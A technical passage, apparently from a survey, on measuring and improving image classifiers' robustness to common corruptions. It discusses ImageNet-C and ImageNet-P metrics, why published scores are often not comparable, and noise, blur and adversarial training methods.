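These are some of the 2019 results for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images, in percent. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
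| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE and that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, since Orhan measured an mCE of 45.7% in 2019 for a network trained on about a billion Instagram images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's inference is still worth checking because later authors use relative mCE in the same way.

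A classifier can get a good relative mCE by doing badly on clean images, because the score depends on how much its error rises under corruption. If the newer model in the invented example had a clean error of 34% instead of 24%, and the same errors under corruption, its relative score would improve from 109% to 72%. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every picture "toucan" gets 99.9% of the images wrong with or without corruption. Its relative mCE is 0, the same as that of a classifier unaffected by corruption, while its ordinary mCE is about 129%.

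A classifier that is more accurate on clean images can also lose more accuracy on corrupted ones. The next table shows the published scores converted back to accuracy, averaged over all corruption types and severities.

| | AlexNet | VGG-11 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5% | 69.0% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under corruption | 21.1% | 26.2% | 39.0% |
| Percentage points lost | 35.4 | 42.8 | 37.1 |
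| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 38% | 51% |

ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105% means that it loses slightly more percentage points of accuracy under corruption than AlexNet does. However, it keeps a clearly larger share of its original accuracy. Both calculations are valid. An operator who wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect in bad weather needs the number of points lost. The share kept is closer to the chance that the network will still recognise an object in fog if it recognises it on a clear day. "Barely changed" is therefore true of the number of added errors, but it would be misleading as a general statement about robustness.

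The scale matters less when two networks have about the same clean error. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 differ by less than one point in clean error, but ResNet-18's mCE is almost nine points lower. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with batch normalisation have even closer clean errors, 25.6% and 25.8%, but their mCEs are 73.4% and 81.6%. So some architectures withstood corruption better than others with similar clean accuracy. The relative scores also show that the VGG networks lost more points than AlexNet, and that the ResNets recovered most of that difference.

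The choice of AlexNet as the baseline affects relative mCE more than ordinary mCE, because the divisor is the rise in AlexNet's error from clean to corrupted images, which can be small. That rise is 48.8 points under impulse noise but only 17.2 under JPEG compression and 13.0 under brightness changes, so one extra point of error under brightness changes counts nearly four times as much as one under impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has a relative corruption error of 229% for JPEG compression. Leaving out this corruption would lower its relative mCE from 117.9% to about 110%.

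AlexNet still has a slightly better relative mCE than ResNet-50 when ResNet-50 replaces it as the baseline. AlexNet then scores about 99%, so its lead shrinks from 5% to about 1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found the clearest gains in DenseNets and ResNeXts. A DenseNet passes each layer's output directly to many later layers, and a ResNeXt runs several parallel branches within each layer. Larger versions did better still. ResNeXt-101 improved on ResNet-50 in all three columns of the first table, so its advantage doesn't depend on how one defines robustness. Multigrid networks and MSDNets, which process an image at several scales at once, had mCEs of 73.3% and 73.6%, although their clean error of 24.6% was slightly higher than ResNet-50's. Shrinking a network didn't help, as two versions of CondenseNet, a pruned network, had mCEs of 80.8% and, for the smaller version, 84.6%.

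Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried changing the image before classification. A contrast correction called CLAHE, followed by five more rounds of training, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 74.5%. A denoising filter instead raised it to 82.1%. They suggest that the filter removed fine detail from images without noise, which reduced accuracy more than the filter improved it on noisy images. The filter might have looked useful in a test limited to noise.

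### Flip probability on ImageNet-P

A classifier that keeps changing its answer across nearly identical video frames is hard to rely on. ImageNet-P simulates such video with sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence starting with an unaltered validation image. The 10 perturbation types are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In eight of them, each frame slightly alters the one before it. In the two noise types, every later frame is instead the first image with new, faint noise added.

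Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and let $k_i$ be the number of times the prediction changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$. Each sequence allows $n-1$ comparisons, so the flip probability for perturbation type $p$ is

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

For noise, $k_i$ is instead the number of later frames whose prediction differs from the first frame's, because the order of the frames has no meaning.

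Comparing adjacent frames measures how often the prediction changes, while comparing every later frame with the first measures how often the prediction differs from the original one. If a network labels four frames toucan, toucan, pelican, toucan, adjacent comparisons give two flips in three, and comparisons with the first frame give one. For toucan, toucan, pelican, pelican, adjacent comparisons give one flip, and comparisons with the first frame give two. The published score doesn't use the same rule for all 10 perturbation types, so code that does will compute a different score.

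In 2019, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scaling sequences, in which the object becomes slightly larger or smaller from frame to frame. At that rate, its prediction changes between four and five times over 30 comparisons. AlexNet's flip probability on the same sequences was 23.5%.

The flip rate divides a network's flip probability by AlexNet's for the same perturbation, and the mean flip rate (mFR) averages the 10 results:

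$$\mathrm{FR}^f_p=\frac{\mathrm{FP}^f_p}{\mathrm{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mFR}^f=\frac{1}{10}\sum_p\mathrm{FR}^f_p$$

ResNet-18's flip rate for scaling is about 66%. Its mean flip rate (mFR) across all perturbations is 72.8%, against 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101. The mFR weights perturbations even more unevenly than the mean corruption error weights corruptions, because each flip probability is divided by AlexNet's. AlexNet's flip probability is 30.1% for shot noise and 4.9% for brightness, so an additional percentage point of flips under brightness adds about six times as much to the mFR as one under shot noise.

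If future networks become so stable that their predictions hardly change between adjacent frames, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing each frame with the one two steps ahead. They also supply noise sequences with larger perturbations for this case. As with ImageNet-C, they provide separate perturbation types for tuning.

### Changes further down the list

Some applications show the user several likely labels, and these can change places while the first one stays the same. The top-5 distance measures such changes. If $\sigma(i)$ is the new rank of the label that was at rank $i$, the distance between two lists simplifies to

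$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\,i-\min(\sigma(i),6)\,\right|$$

The top-5 distance adds up how many places each of the top five labels from an earlier frame has moved, counting everything below fifth place as sixth. If the first two labels swap, each moves one place and the distance is 2. If the fifth label drops to sixth or to six-hundredth, the distance is 1, because the user no longer sees it in either case. Reversing the order of the five labels gives 12. Averaging the distance over frames, dividing by AlexNet's result and averaging over the 10 perturbations gives the mean top-5 distance, or mT5D.

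Between adjacent scaling frames, ResNet-18's top-five lists differed by 3.6 on average, nearly as much as two swaps of neighbouring entries would produce. Relative to AlexNet's 100% on both measures, ResNet-50 had an mT5D of 78.3% and an mFR of 58.0%, while ResNeXt-101 had 65.9% and 43.2%. The newer networks were steadier mainly in their first answer, so an application that displays five suggestions would have benefited less from them.

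Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to compare the probabilities that networks assign to the labels. Networks differ in how well those probabilities match their accuracy, so a ten-point change in probability may mean something different for each network.

### Stability must be read beside accuracy

A classifier that always answers "toucan" has an mFR of 0 because its prediction never changes, and its mT5D is 0 too if its list of five labels is fixed. Training can also make a real network's predictions more stable but less accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training, which penalises a network when its output for a noisy image differs from its output for the clean original. The best version lowered ResNet-50's mFR from 58% to 57%, but every version they tested raised its mCE, even though the added noise might have been expected to help with the noise corruptions. Methods such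 as AugMix also train a network to give similar answers for altered copies of an image, so they need the same accuracy check before a lower flip rate counts as a gain.

Accuracy on the perturbed frames can't replace the flip probability, because it doesn't measure how often predictions change. If four frames show a toucan, the series toucan, toucan, pelican, pelican and the series toucan, pelican, toucan, pelican are both 50% correct, but the first has one flip in three comparisons and the second has three. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026), a study of networks that learn new classes over time, describes CIFAR100-P as a test of stability but scores it by accuracy, then averages the result with accuracy on CIFAR100-C to get a single robustness score. Its method raises accuracy on CIFAR100-P by about 2.5 points, but neither that gain nor the combined score shows whether predictions also change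 less often. The Noisy Student paper reports both accuracy and flip rate on ImageNet-P, so readers can judge both.

Stable predictions can be useful evidence of correctness if a test also rules out classifiers that give the same answer whatever the image shows. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate the confidence of a prediction by making 20 versions of the image's internal features with a different visual style and measuring the share for which the prediction stays the same. They multiply this by the share of predictions that change when they distort the features that carry the content. The "toucan" classifier would keep its answer in both tests, so its estimated confidence would be $1\times0=0$. In their experiments on CIFAR100-C with ResNet-50, adding the second factor brought the confidence estimates closer to actual accuracy for all the adaptation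 methods they tried.

### Why published scores are often not comparable

Two papers can report ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C using different metrics, which is most confusing when both call the metric mCE. *PushPull-Net* (2024) defines mCE as the plain average of the error rates, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. By that definition, ResNet-50's mCE in the 2019 results would be 61.0%, which looks better than ResNeXt-101's normalised 62.2%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) divides by the errors of its own ordinary network, which therefore scores 1. The paper's best score on CIFAR-10-C, 0.64, is relative to that network rather than to AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting both the plain average and the AlexNet-normalised score.

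That paper also points out that research groups prepare the images in slightly different ways. It takes its AlexNet errors and its image preparation from the same earlier work, which keeps the numerator and denominator of the corruption error consistent. Dividing a network's error on images corrupted in memory by AlexNet's error on the released files mixes two tests. For Ford and colleagues' ordinary network under Gaussian noise, dividing by AlexNet's published error of 88.6% gives a corruption error of 67.4% when the images are corrupted in memory and 71.6% when they come from the released files.

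Many recent papers report plain accuracy, which needs no baseline but still depends on the severity of the corruptions. *Later Is Better* (Cha, Yoon and Lee, 2026) studies how to speed up vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them together. Merging similar patches reduces computation but lowers accuracy on corrupted images. With the merging spread evenly over the layers, a small transformer called DeiT-S classified 70.5% of the images correctly at severity 1 and 38.0% at severity 5. The average over all five levels was 56.4%, so reporting only severity 5 would lower the result by 18 points.

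The severity level also changes the size of an improvement. Cha and colleagues found that leaving most of the merging to the later layers raised accuracy by 0.52 points at severity 1 and by 1.17 points at severity 5. Their main result is the severity-5 gain. The average gain over the five severities is 0.85 points, which readers can calculate only because the paper gives results for each level.

The number of corruption types also varies. Cha and colleagues and Nam and colleagues use the standard 15 for their main ImageNet-C results. Tran and colleagues average over all 19 types for CIFAR100-C, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also counts 19 types in ImageNet-C. The difference is small for AlexNet, whose average error is 78.9% over 15 types and 78.1% over 19. The difference may be larger for a network that handles spatter or strong colours unusually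 well, and it could reverse the ranking of two networks with similar scores.

Some evaluations use only part of the images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* draws 100,000 of the 950,000 images at random for each severity. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models' robustness to adversarial attacks and common corruptions, uses a subset of 5,000 images per corruption, which researchers have adopted. Cha and colleagues use that subset for ImageNet-C-bar and 3D Common Corruptions, but test on all 50,000 images for ImageNet-C. With 5,000 images, the accuracy on one corruption has a standard error of up to 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the full set. Averaging over 15 corruptions reduces this error only partly if the same photographs appear under each one, since an unusually easy selection is easy under every corruption. A comparison of two models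 is more precise than either score alone when both are tested on the same 5,000 images, but it loses this advantage when one is tested on the subset and the other on the full set.

Scores also depend on whether the network adapts during testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark for a fixed network, but test-time adaptation methods update the network on the unlabelled test images as they arrive. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, an adaptation method called EATA raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer at severity 5 from 38.1% to 52.7%. With adaptation, the order of the images can also affect the score. Nam and colleagues report 21.0% for ResNet-50 with EATA when each test stream contained a single corruption, and 31.9% when the corruption changed within the stream. A fixed network would get the same score in both cases, apart from differences in which images the streams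 contain.

| Work | What it reports | Types | Severities | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | mCE and relative mCE, divided by AlexNet's errors | 15 | 1–5 | all 50,000 per type and severity |
| *PushPull-Net* | plain average error, under the name mCE | 15 | 1–5 | ImageNet-C and CIFAR10-C |
| *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* | a result for each severity | 19 | 1–5, separately | 100,000 per severity, across all types |
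| Nam and colleagues | accuracy and calibration error during adaptation | 15 | 5 | ImageNet-C, CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C |
| Tran and colleagues | accuracy | 19 | 1–5, and 5 alone | CIFAR100-C |
| Cha and colleagues | accuracy | 15 | mainly 5 | all 50,000 per type |

Even a network's name may not identify it precisely enough to compare scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 62.2% for ResNeXt-101, while Orhan reports 66.6%. The two networks have the same depth and nearly the same clean error (21.0% and 20.7%), but one has 64 narrow branches in each block and the other has 32 wider ones. They may also have been trained differently.

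Most of these problems disappear if authors publish the clean error, all 75 error rates, the exact network and the source of the images. Readers can then calculate the mCE with any baseline, the relative mCE, the average accuracy or the result at severity 5. An mCE alone gives only a rough average error rate. Multiplying an AlexNet-normalised mCE by 0.789, AlexNet's average error, gives 60.5% for ResNet-50, whose actual average is 61.0%. The estimate can be less accurate for a network that is much better on some corruptions than on others, and results at a single severity can't be calculated from the mCE.

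## Training on the corruptions themselves

The most direct way to lower a network's mCE is to apply the 15 test corruptions to its training images. A low score then shows mainly that the network has learned those 15 functions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage the method and ask researchers to disclose its use. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) do this by putting a score in brackets if the training included a test corruption. They also report a second average that leaves out the three noise types.

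The rule assumes that training on one corruption doesn't help with others. If it did, a network trained on the 15 types would be ready for new ones too, and the rule wouldn't matter. The early experiments support this assumption for some pairs of corruptions but not for all.

### From one blur to another

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, by training it further for three passes through a mixture of sharp and blurred images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

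| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and defocus, radius 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Sharp and defocus, radii 2 to 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Defocus, radius 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

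Hendrycks and Dietterich cite this work as evidence that training on one type of blur is not enough to handle others. That is true of defocus and horizontal motion, where accuracy fell by two to three points. But training on camera shake raised accuracy under the strongest defocus from 61.0% to 82.4%, about four fifths of the gain from training on defocus itself. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that training on defocus doesn't help with horizontal motion because defocus removes detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it in only one. Their simulated camera shake followed thousands of random curved paths, which may be why training on it helped with every blur in the table.

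The fourth row is the best case for training on a known corruption. If a camera is always out of focus by the same amount, training on that blur alone gives 88.4% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the mixture of defocus strengths. But if someone then repaired the lens, accuracy would drop to 16.1%. Including sharp images in training prevents this drop but lowers accuracy by about half a point.

Training on the expected corruptions is therefore sensible when an operator knows them, as with a factory camera above a conveyor belt that always moves at the same speed. The network should then be tested on that camera's pictures, and the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions doesn't apply because nobody is claiming general robustness. This training can also be faster to use than repairing the images. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact blur, and the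 original network scored 87.0% on the repaired images from a subset of the validation set. The network fine-tuned on the mixture scored 87.2% on the same images without deblurring, which took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor of the time.

### From one noise to another

The strongest evidence for the rule comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so that people and networks could do the same task. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose a category. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with 16 outputs from scratch on distorted images.

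A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. But it usually did little better on other distortions than a network trained on ordinary photographs, and sometimes did worse. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

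Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks, each on eight kinds of images that left out one of the two noises. Both networks did well on the kinds they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing would give 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them. Researchers still use these networks and the human responses to compare machine and human vision, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

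The distortions were severe. Salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, while the strongest impulse noise in ImageNet-C replaces 27% of the colour values. Uniform noise was added to images already converted to grey and reduced to 30% contrast. Rusak and colleagues cite this severity as one reason their own results with noise were better.

A similar experiment on milder corruptions had the opposite result. Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could generate except one, and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy averaged 91.9% over the 13 types they could test this way, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary network. Most of the missing types were similar to one still in the training set. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 93.4% on shot noise when the networks trained on speckle noise,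 and from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur when they trained on defocus blur. It rose by less than a point on fog and fell by almost a point on brightness, but the ordinary network already scored 90.0% and 94.9% on these, so there was little room to improve. Because so many of the corruptions are nearly the same, holding out one at a time is a weak test of how well a network will handle new ones.

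### A separate expert for each corruption

A single network may also do worse on each corruption when it has to learn several. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this with a mixture of experts. They fine-tuned one VGG-16 network on clean images, a second on clean and noisy images, and a third on clean and blurred ones. A much smaller gating network looks at each image and assigns three weights that add up to one. The final prediction uses the weighted average of the experts' class probabilities:

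$$\mathbf{p}(x)=w_{\text{clean}}(x)\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{clean}}(x)+w_{\text{noise}}(x)\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{noise}}(x)+w_{\text{blur}}(x)\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{blur}}(x)$$

To train the gating network, Dodge and Karam first computed the best weights for each distortion type and strength on validation images. Nearly equal weights worked best under weak distortions, but most of the weight went to the matching expert under strong ones.

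Each score is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, with a maximum of 1. On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, the mixture scored 0.49 averaged over noise and blur, compared with 0.44 for one network trained on both distortions and 0.27 for the clean expert. On the easier Caltech101, the mixture led the single network by only 0.02. The noise expert alone did no better than the clean expert on Caltech256's blurred images, scoring 0.19 against 0.20.

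The gating network doesn't need a label for an image's distortion, but the system's designer must choose the list of distortions in advance, an assumption that Hendrycks and Dietterich point out. Given a foggy image, the network can only divide the weight among experts for clean, noisy and blurred images. Each added distortion also requires another expert with about 135 million parameters, so covering clean images and every ImageNet-C corruption would take about 2.2 billion. Dodge and Karam reduced the total by letting experts share some of their parameters.

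### What Gaussian noise improves and worsens

Many researchers have tried the simpler approach of training on Gaussian noise alone, in the hope that it helps with other corruptions. This is still training on one of the test corruptions. Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image, drawing its standard deviation anew each time between zero and an upper limit. The table shows their models' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, with a limit of 0.1. The last column is for adversarial training, in which each training image carries a small change chosen to mislead the network.

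| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 76.6 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 85.7 | 19.4 | 55.3 |

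(These 15 types include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost.)

Noise training raised average accuracy by 4.9 points. Accuracy fell on eight of the 15 corruption types, but the gains on noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression outweighed those losses. With an upper limit of 0.4, the average fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's.

How much noise training appears to help depends on the score. In similar experiments by Yin and colleagues, it raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9% but lowered mCE only from 100 to 98, with the ordinary network as the baseline. Noise training raised the error rate in fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, which nearly tripled fog's contribution to mCE. Adversarial training raised average accuracy to 81.0% but worsened mCE to 108.

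### An explanation from spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues explain these gains and losses by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry the overall shading and large shapes, while high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in the low frequencies.

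To find which frequencies a corruption changes, they subtract the original image from the corrupted one and measure the share of the difference that lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a much higher share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur removes fine detail, so the difference between the blurred and original images is also mainly high-frequency. Fog adds broad, low-frequency clouds.

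The case of contrast follows from its definition. Lowering contrast to a fraction $k$ turns each value $x$ into $\bar{x}+k(x-\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the image's average. The difference from the original is then

$$c(x)-x=-(1-k)(x-\bar{x})$$

which is a faded negative of the photograph itself. Like the photograph, it consists mostly of low frequencies.

According to this explanation, training with noise makes the fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to rely more on broad patterns. It then becomes more robust to corruptions that disturb the detail but less robust to those that disturb the broad patterns. Networks can use either kind of information. In one experiment, ImageNet networks reached over 30% accuracy on images filtered down to blobs of colour, and about 50% on images that contained only fine detail almost invisible to people.

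Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to the images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. In a second test, they added random noise in a very narrow band of low frequencies, and the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. They also trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail. Like noise training, the filter improved results under noise and worsened them under fog and low contrast. It also improved results under blur.

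The explanation accounts less well for how noise training affects accuracy on blurred images. Ford and colleagues found that accuracy improved on only one of five kinds of blur, glass blur. Yin and colleagues found that it improved on three and got worse on two.

Frequency alone also doesn't explain how to protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, which contain most of the content of photographs. The fog function also compresses the picture's contrast as well as adding a cloud, and additive noise with the same spectrum doesn't reproduce that compression.

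Another possible reason that noise-trained networks struggle with low contrast is that training with noise teaches them to disregard small differences between pixels. At ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting, only 5% of the contrast remains, so the differences that define the object become as small as the ones the networks have learned to disregard. The experiments above don't distinguish this explanation from the one based on frequency.

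### Tuned noise, Patch Gaussian and ANT

Rusak and colleagues got much larger benefits from Gaussian noise by adjusting how they applied it. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, kept half of each batch clean, and tried nine noise strengths. A single standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, which is above the benchmark's maximum of 0.38 for Gaussian noise. All results in the table are accuracy in percent, and the ImageNet-C results come from the released files.

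| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C, all 15 types | Without the 3 noises | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46 | 39 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 54 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 45 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 44 | 39 |
| ANT, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 44 | 43 |
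| ANT, neighbouring pixels related | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 44 | 41 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 47 | 51 |

The two rows for Gaussian noise show why the benchmark has its rule. One network trained on the same five noise strengths as the test, and the other on a strength not in the test. Their overall scores are almost equal, but the first network did better on Gaussian noise (67% to 58%) and about two points worse on the 12 types without noise. Similarly, AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, ranks fifth in the table on all 15 types but first when the noise types are excluded.

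Even on those 12 types, training with Gaussian noise at 0.5 gained 4.8 points over ordinary training, so the benefit isn't limited to noise. Ford and colleagues, who trained an Inception v3 from scratch with noise on every image, had gained only 3.9 points across all the released files. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from scratch and got worse results than from fine-tuning.

Noise can be a strong baseline and still lower accuracy in fog, as in the earlier results. Rusak and colleagues' network lost about two points in fog and kept the same accuracy under low contrast, but testing on the released files tends to hide this kind of damage. On images corrupted in memory, Ford and colleagues' noise training lowered accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%, while on the files the averages were practically equal. Yin and colleagues also tested in memory and measured a fall from 57.2% to 47.4%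 for a ResNet-50 trained with noise. Anyone using noise augmentation should therefore check fog and contrast on uncompressed images before relying on the average.

Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds the noise to only a small patch of each training image. The rest of the image keeps its fine detail, so the network can still learn to use that detail. In the table, Patch Gaussian improved accuracy less than adding noise to the whole image did, but it was the only method that produced a large improvement in fog, from 46% to 54%. Accuracy in snow fell from 33% to 30%.

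Adversarial noise training, or ANT, replaces the Gaussian distribution with one that a second network learns. This generator receives random Gaussian numbers and turns them into whatever noise makes the classifier fail most often. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),y\right)\right]$$

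Training adjusts the generator's weights $\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong its output is, and the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower it. The generator treats every pixel separately and does not take the photograph as input, so it cannot tailor a pattern to a particular image. A fixed limit on the total size of the noise stops the generator from simply obscuring the picture.

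In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator and 20% get noise from earlier versions. Without those earlier versions, the classifier loses some of its accuracy on earlier noises, and overall accuracy drops from 51.1% to 48.9%. Rusak and colleagues also start a new generator three times per pass through the data to avoid getting stuck on one kind of noise. In a second version of ANT, each noise value can depend on neighbouring pixels, which allows small clumps that resemble snowflakes. This version was 39% accurate on images with snow, compared with 36% for the first.

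ANT made the classifier far more tolerant of noise. The median amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 39.0 for the ordinary network to 74.8 with Gaussian training and 136.7 with ANT. But on the 12 corruption types other than noise, ANT scored only 0.6 points higher than Gaussian training.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. Ford and colleagues found that this helped on CIFAR-10-C almost as much as training with Gaussian noise did. Adversarial training was better on all five blurs and reduced accuracy less under low contrast.

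Adversarial training did much worse on full-size images. Rusak and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 reached 29.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% after ordinary training, and a ResNet-152 reached 35.0%, compared with 45.0%. The ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% under low contrast. Accuracy improved on some corruptions, mostly those that affect fine detail. The ResNet-50 improved from 44.8% to 53.4% on pixelated images and from 26.8% to 30.8% under glass blur.

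Part of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's loss comes from its lower accuracy on clean images, which was only 60.5%. It kept 48% of that accuracy under corruption, while the ordinary network kept 52% of its own. By this measure the adversarially trained network was slightly less robust, but the gap is far smaller than the ten-point difference in the scores suggests.

Whether adversarial and corruption robustness are independent depends on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues derive a direct link. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error with probability $\mu$. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

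$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If noise of 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, $d$ is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the same noise typically moves it a distance of $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5. An attacker who knows the right direction needs to go only one twenty-fourth as far as the random noise does. The real networks that Ford and colleagues measured lay close to this relationship, although their boundaries aren't flat.

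A related theorem holds for any classifier. If a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies of an image cause errors, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Protecting noisy images against attack therefore requires a very low error rate under noise. Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave some protection against attacks. Under a very weak attack that changed each colour value by at most 0.001, it raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, compared with 58.5% for adversarial training.

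No such theorem covers fog or low contrast, where one kind of robustness can rise while the other falls. The same can happen under noise if the images are simple enough. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network appears to resist small changes by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

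The link with noise is still useful for checking defences against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Adding random noise takes much less work than designing a new attack, so it is a quick way to raise doubts about a defence. But it can't replace a wider test. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 was right on 35.2% of the images with Gaussian noise, almost the same as the ordinary network's 35.7%, so the noise test alone would not have revealed its 4.6% accuracy in fog.

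## Augmentations that leave out the test corruptions

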